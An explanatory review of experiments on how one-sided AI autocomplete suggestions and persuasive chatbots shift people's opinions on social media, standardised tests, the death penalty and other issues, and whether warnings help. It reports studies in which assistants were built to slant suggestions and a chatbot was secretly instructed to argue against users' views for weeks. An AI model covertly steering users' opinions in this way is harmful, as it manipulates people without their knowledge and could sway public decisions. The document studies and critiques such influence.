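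There is good evidence that arguing for a position in writing can shift attitudes without any AI. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran the same experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 people. Some wrote a neutral essay, and others wrote in favour of a policy most of them could be expected to oppose, usually an increase in tuition fees (Association for Psychological Science, *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*). The students who argued for the policy ended up viewing it more favourably than those who wrote the neutral essay.

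But the study casts doubt on the usual explanation for this change. Dissonance theory predicts a larger shift when people feel free to refuse, because they can't blame the essay on an instruction. Vaidis and colleagues found no significant difference between students who had a choice and those who did not. The result also fits poorly with self-perception theory, since an essay written under orders reveals little about its author's beliefs. A simpler possibility is that working on arguments for a position makes them easier to remember.

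If that is the mechanism, an assistant could persuade someone who never felt any conflict. But the comparison is limited, because the students had to think of the arguments themselves, while participants in the 2023 experiment were given many of them by GPT-3 and could ignore its suggestions.

### From thinking of ideas to judging them

Bhat and colleagues reused the writing tool and the social media question from the 2023 experiment to study what happens while people write. Three of the four researchers had worked on that experiment. The team interviewed 19 new participants from the United States and Britain, who watched a replay of their writing session and described what they had been thinking when each suggestion appeared.

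Their study uses the 1,291 logged sessions that remained from the 2023 experiment after incomplete and unusual records were removed. Only 829 of them involved an assistant, and in the other 462 people wrote without one. Because the data are the same, the study can help explain the earlier result but does not independently confirm it.

Theories of writing usually start with the writer searching their memory for ideas and then putting them into words. Bhat and colleagues describe a different process, which they call reactive writing. Its three steps are attention capture, agreement-governed inclusion and post-hoc personalisation.

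In the first step, a suggestion interrupts the writer's thinking. Writers often pause to work out what to say, and the tool offered text at each pause. One participant, a trained writer, complained that he was only reading and no longer thinking about what he was writing. He began typing faster to keep suggestions from appearing.

The logs support this account, since the assistant supplied a good deal of text but saved little time.

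| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the post taken from the assistant | 31% | 25% |
| Writing time without an assistant | 269 seconds | 237 seconds |
| Writing time with an assistant | 248–250 seconds | 213 seconds |
| Time saved | 7.5% | 10% |

Suggestions were on the screen for about 110 seconds per session. Bhat and colleagues calculated that they would have been visible for only 72 seconds if writers had paused as often as people do when writing alone. They conclude that writers spent at least the remaining 40 seconds or so evaluating suggestions. Writers may have spent some of that time waiting for the text, which appeared letter by letter. People saved about a third of their time in the experiment with Indian and American writers, where suggestions appeared almost at once.

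In the second step, the writer decides whether to keep the suggestion, mainly by asking whether they agree with it. Many participants kept sentences they would not have written themselves, as long as the content did not contradict their beliefs. Some admired the prose or took it as a sign of expertise, and two said they accepted later suggestions without reading them to the end, because the earlier ones had been good. Three others found the assistant mostly irritating.

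A writer can agree with every suggested sentence and still end up with a post that does not reflect their views. Suppose someone believes social media has five benefits and five harms that roughly balance. If the assistant suggests only the harms, the writer will agree with each one and may accept all five. One participant had planned to write mostly about the positives but accepted critical suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong".

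This also helps explain why writers felt in control. They could reject any sentence, and one participant said the assistant hadn't influenced him at all, since he had turned down some of its suggestions. But the writers couldn't choose which ideas the assistant offered. Bhat and colleagues compare this with agenda-setting in the news, where editors affect what the public thinks about by choosing which stories to cover.

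In the third step, writers made the accepted text personal by shortening sentences, swapping in their own words and adding examples from their lives, but they usually kept the main idea. One participant accepted a sentence saying that social media was good overall, deleted "overall" because he was unsure that the benefits outweighed the harms, and then explained from his own experience why it was good. Bhat and colleagues suggest that this process is how suggestions change opinions, since people find arguments more convincing when they have helped to develop them. They did not check whether the writers who elaborated most also changed their survey answers most.

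### Influence without acceptance

Suggestions could affect a post even when the writer rejected them. Two participants who disliked the positive assistant's suggestions said the suggestions made them want to argue back. They wrote about the same subjects from the other side, so the suggestions determined their topics without persuading them. Another participant rejected a suggestion and then wrote his own version of it.

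Bhat and colleagues looked for this pattern in the logs by using language models to sort the suggestions and posts into 20 topics, such as privacy, loneliness and news. The odds of a topic appearing in a post were 3.97 times as high if the writer had seen at least one suggestion about it. When they counted only words that writers had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. If 20% of writers who saw no suggestion about a topic wrote about it, these ratios would correspond to about 50% and 29% of those who saw one.

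The second figure shows that the link goes beyond accepted text, but it does not separate the effect of rejected suggestions from that of accepted ones. For example, someone who accepts a sentence about loneliness may then type a story about a lonely friend. The evidence that rejected suggestions steered writers therefore comes mainly from the interviews. These took place only minutes after the writing, but people still had to reconstruct their thoughts.

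The odds also don't prove that the suggestions caused people to choose those topics, because the model based its suggestions on what the writer had already typed. If a participant begins with "My daughter feels left out when", the model will probably suggest something about loneliness, which the participant was probably going to write about anyway. The log then shows a suggestion on that topic followed by more text on it, just as it would if the suggestion had provided the idea. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal".

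The 2023 experiment assigned assistants at random, so differences in topics between whole groups show an effect of the assistants. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their posts to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without an assistant, and those with the positive assistant wrote more about global connections, friends and family. However, the posts include suggested text that participants accepted, so this comparison cannot show how much the suggestions affected the text participants wrote themselves.

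*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment that compared what people wrote with and without AI suggestions. With suggestions, people's answers were closer to the AI's in wording, structure and sentiment. They also tended to be closer in overall meaning, but that difference could have been due to chance. The effect was strongest when the AI gave a complete answer and weaker when it gave an outline, which supports the idea that people use finished prose in place of their own.

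Researchers could test whether suggestions give writers new ideas by waiting until two writers had typed similar openings, then randomly showing one a suggestion about loneliness and the other a suggestion about privacy. They could then track the topics in the words the writers typed themselves, analyzing those who accepted the suggestion separately from those who ignored it. A survey afterwards could show whether the suggested topic also affected writers' opinions of social media.

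Bhat and colleagues propose that writing assistants hold back inline suggestions until the writer's direction is clear, and put anything that might introduce a new topic or opinion in a sidebar. They also propose showing several options, so that a single polished sentence does not look like the obvious way to continue. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* tested an indicator that showed people how similar their text was to the AI's as they wrote. Participants used it to decide when to rephrase. Rephrasing might not protect their opinions, since the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed often rephrased a suggestion and kept its idea.

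## One-sided suggestions on five public issues, and whether warnings help

The 2023 experiment covered only one issue, relied on people's memory of their earlier opinions and had no group that only read the arguments. Four of the five researchers then joined Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral student at Cornell University, to run two experiments that filled these gaps. *Science Advances* published them in March 2026 as *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*.

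### Writing with the arguments or only reading them

Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about the use of standardised tests in education. One group wrote without help. Another had inline suggestions from GPT-3.5, each about 24 words long, that favoured the tests. The third had no assistant but first read a fixed list of the model's arguments. Afterwards everyone gave their opinion of the tests on a five-point scale, along with opinions on several unrelated topics that disguised the purpose of the study.

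People who wrote with the suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than people who wrote without help. If the standard deviation of the answers was about 1.3 points, *d* would be a little under 0.4, compared with about 0.2 in 2023.

The list had a weaker effect than the suggestions. Readers of the list could learn the same points, so it is unlikely that suggestions work only by telling people things they did not know. The arguments themselves may still have persuaded people, though. A list is easy to skim, and people may forget some of it by the time they write. Suggestions appear repeatedly and fit the sentence in progress, so writers probably read them more carefully. A closer comparison would show people a replay of someone else's session, so they saw the same suggestions at the same moments but wrote nothing.

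### People who accepted nothing

About 30% of the people who were shown suggestions did not accept any, and their opinions shifted too. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that merely seeing the suggestions may therefore be enough to shift opinions.

Random assignment balanced the full groups, but participants who accepted no suggestions selected themselves, so comparing them with everyone who wrote unaided can mislead. Suppose the unaided writers' opinions of the tests average 3.0. If the people who accept nothing are mostly confident writers who happen to like tests, they might average 3.4 even if the suggestions have no effect, and the comparison would wrongly show a shift of 0.4. If they are mostly opponents of tests who would average 2.6 without suggestions, a real shift of 0.4 would bring them to 3.0, and the comparison would show no difference.

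The second error seems more likely. In 2023, people accepted fewer suggestions from an assistant that disagreed with the opinion they recalled having. If that happened here too, the people who accepted nothing started out further from the assistant's position than the average participant, and their true shift was larger than it looks. Researchers could find out by disabling the tab key for a random half of the participants, who would then see suggestions but be unable to accept them.

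Some of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed rejected a suggested sentence but still wrote about its subject, so a writer who accepts no suggestions has not necessarily ignored them.

### Four more issues and an earlier measurement

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. They then randomly assigned each person to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas. The suggestions, now from GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Those on the death penalty favored abolition. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant who typed "In my view" and got a suggestion that the death penalty should be illegal because the US constitution prohibits cruel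 and unusual punishment.

Opinions had moved towards the assistant's side since they were measured weeks earlier, while those of the control group had not moved. The earlier measurement removes the problem of faulty memory. It also helps with the people who accepted no suggestions, because their later answers can be compared with their own earlier ones. Because the suggestions did not all favour the same political camp, a general drift to the left or right during those weeks cannot explain the result.

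Few participants noticed anything wrong. About three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced their thinking.

### Warnings before and after writing

Since people did not notice the bias, Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected that pointing it out would protect them. In the second experiment, they warned some participants before the task and told others straight after it what the assistant had been doing. Neither measure reduced the shift.

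This failure strengthens the main finding in one respect, because a warning about bias practically reveals the study's purpose. Participants who were only trying to give the expected answer should have responded differently after reading it.

Press accounts differ on what the warning said. Science News likens it to ChatGPT's standing notice that it can make mistakes, whereas Naaman said that people were told the AI would be biased. The difference matters because a notice about mistakes gives a writer no reason to look for a slant.

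The experiment could probably have detected a very effective warning, but it may also have been too small to detect a moderately useful one. If the 1,097 people were split equally into four groups (no assistant, assistant without a warning, assistant with a warning, and assistant with a debriefing), each group had about 274. By the rule of 16 ÷ *d*², an 80% chance of detecting a warning that halved an effect of 0.36 standard deviations would require about 490 people per group. If people's earlier opinions predicted their later ones well (a correlation of 0.8), about 180 per group would be enough, but detecting a 28% reduction would still require nearly 600.

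Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings need to appear alongside the suggestions. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested something similar with 669 British writers. Each wrote paragraphs about political proposals and received AI-written versions, which they could edit. Some had to acknowledge a pop-up before editing and again before choosing between the two versions. Depending on the group, the pop-up said that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, that it tends to make writing clearer, or both. None of the pop-ups had a reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it to their own.

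As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before he asks an AI for help. That may keep his first ideas his own, but none of these experiments tested whether it prevents changes of opinion. In the tissue experiments by Vicente and Matute, practising alone first did not stop people from copying the AI's mistakes.

### Describing an assistant's values

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, May 2026) had a more encouraging result. Its 149 participants, in India and the United States, did writing tasks taken from Agarwal and colleagues, such as describing a favourite food or asking a boss for leave. Before writing, some participants saw bar charts of the AI's supposed values, which showed GPT-4o's answers to 15 survey questions, including how important family, work and religion were in its life.

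The researchers measured reliance, the share of the finished text that came from the assistant. It averaged 36.4% without the charts and 23.8% among people who saw them at the start. Two other groups first answered the same questions about themselves. Reliance was 29.7% in the group that then saw only the AI's answers, and 32.2% in the group that saw them next to their own.

Only the drop to 23.8% was statistically significant, and the four groups did not differ significantly when tested together (*p* = 0.127). Each person wrote two texts, and the comparison seems to have treated these as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The charts may well reduce reliance, but the study needs repeating with more people.

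Even if Gao and colleagues' result were solid, it would not contradict the finding that warnings failed, because they did not examine whether anyone's opinion had changed. Their suggestions were mostly unrelated to the values in the charts, and a topic like favourite food is not a contested public issue. How much people rely on suggestions is also a poor measure of influence if those who accept none still change their minds.

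### Why warnings do better in conversations

Warnings have reduced persuasion by chatbots. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss a political topic with a model set up to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warnings roughly halved the change in opinion. Also telling people which side the model would take made no detectable further difference.

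In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. A message saying ChatGPT was biased against the participant's party cut persuasion by 28%.

| Study | What people learned | What the researchers measured | Result |
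|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The writing assistant is biased | Opinion on the issue | No reduction in the shift |
| Röttger and colleagues | AI changes how a writer comes across | Edits to the AI's paragraph and preference for it | No reliable change |
| Gao and colleagues | The assistant's supposed values | Share of the text from the assistant | Significantly lower in one of three groups |
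| Orchinik and Rand | Chatbots can be prompted to persuade | Opinion after a conversation | Shift 48% smaller |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT is biased against their party | Agreement with an economic misconception | Shift 28% smaller |

The transcripts from DiGiuseppe and Robison suggest why the setting might matter. People who read the strongest message wrote more and argued back more. Users can dispute a position that a chatbot states, but an inline suggestion continues their own sentence and gives them no one to argue with. The studies also differ in their topics, models and warnings, so finding the cause would take an experiment that gave the same warning to people writing with autocomplete and people talking to a chatbot.

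Warnings can also do harm when the AI is right, by making people less likely to give up mistaken beliefs. In the economic conversations, 34.4% of people without a warning completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% of those who read the strongest warning.

An alternative is to change the tool. Röttger and colleagues had the model write several versions of each paragraph and used a separate program to choose the one closest to the writer's position. This cut the exaggeration of people's opinions by 55%, while instructing the model to preserve the writer's position had no significant effect. But writers then preferred the AI's version for 48.8% of paragraphs, down from 58.9%, so a company that made the change would risk losing users.

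### "20,000 people in Pennsylvania"

Naaman argues that a biased model with many users could sway a whole population. He told Science News that "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to change the outcome of an election. That number is reasonable for a close race. Donald Trump won Pennsylvania by about 44,000 votes in 2016, so he would have lost the state if about 22,000 of his voters had switched to Hillary Clinton, although he would still have won the presidency. It is harder to estimate how many people would have to use a biased assistant for 22,000 of them to switch.

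The best evidence on everyday use comes from a chatbot study, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built the chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For some voters, it had secret instructions to argue against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

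Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by an estimated 0.034 standard deviations, though the true effect could be zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert effect would amount to about 1 percentage point and the effect of the open conversation to about 21.

The table applies these effects to the 22,000 votes, along with the ten-point difference from the 2023 experiment.

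| Source of the effect | Change in support among users | Voters who would have to use the tool |
|---|---|---|
| One openly persuasive conversation | 21 points | 105,000 |
| One essay with a one-sided assistant (2023) | 10 points | 220,000 |
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 1 point | 2.2 million |

The last figure is more than a third of everyone who voted in Pennsylvania in 2016. The first two look more achievable, but they assume that people discuss or write about the relevant topic. The covert chatbot, however, brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy.

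An inline assistant would be limited in a similar way, since it can only continue what someone has chosen to write. But when someone does write about a public issue, the assistant's influence may be closer to that of the open conversation, which moved opinions by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, roughly as much as the suggestions about standardised tests did. How often people write about elections with autocomplete on is unknown. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting.

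All three calculations also treat a changed opinion as a changed vote. Someone who turns against the death penalty after writing an essay may still vote for the same party. If only one in ten people who changed their opinion also changed their vote, each figure in the table would be ten times as high. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects of AI conversations on behaviour such as donating, but party loyalty is harder to change than a donation to a cause.

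### How long the effect lasts

Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions only in the short term. A side test by Velez and colleagues gives some idea of how long such effects last. They paid participants to discuss social media, also the subject of the 2023 experiment, with the chatbot, which was either favourable or balanced. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the difference was still 0.101. About 60% of the effect therefore remained, although the estimate is imprecise.

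This is also the closest thing to an independent replication of the 2023 result, since a different team found an effect of similar size. But that team used a chatbot, and no outside group seems to have repeated the autocomplete experiments.

There was little sign in the eight-week study that repetition made up for fading. Weekly surveys showed no growing effect. The third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for the subject averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the lowest third, but they were no more persuaded. Both numbers are small, so the result is weak evidence about people who write about politics with a slanted assistant every day.

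### How strong a slant real products have

Models on the market lean to one side on many issues, but usually less uniformly than the assistants in these experiments. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested whether such leanings influence voters who discuss a policy with a model. When the researchers told a model to argue for one side, opinions shifted by more than 10 percentage points relative to ordinary conversations. Without that instruction, the same models had no detectable effect, and the results ruled out even the smallest effect the researchers had defined in advance as meaningful.

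This null result makes it less likely that ordinary chatbots are already changing many votes by accident. It may not apply to suggested text, because a model answering a question can mention both sides, while one finishing a sentence has to continue it in one direction.

Ordinary writing tools can also distort opinions without favouring a side. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, people used Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT to help write paragraphs based on their own opinions. Readers judged these paragraphs 4.5 points more extreme, on a 100-point scale, than those the same people wrote alone. The AI-assisted paragraphs also persuaded readers slightly more, by 1.4 points. A writing assistant may therefore affect people who never use it, but in this study it strengthened arguments on both sides.

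### Whether opposing influences cancel out

If half of all voters used an assistant that favoured one candidate and the other half used an equally persuasive one that favoured the rival, both assistants would change minds, but their effects on the total vote would cancel out. With a 60 to 40 split, the net effect would be a fifth of what it would be if all voters used the same assistant.

The slants of real products probably cancel out less than this on any single issue, because models from different companies tend to lean the same way. They could cancel out more across issues. Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 models with American politicians and voters and found that the same model could be more liberal than strong Democrats on one topic and more conservative than strong Republicans on another. A voter moved left on one issue and right on another has no clear reason to change parties.

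A company that wanted to help one candidate could avoid such mixed signals but would risk being discovered. Participants in the eight-week study rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues add that independent audits could catch such a change, because covert persuasion has to appear in the text the system produces.
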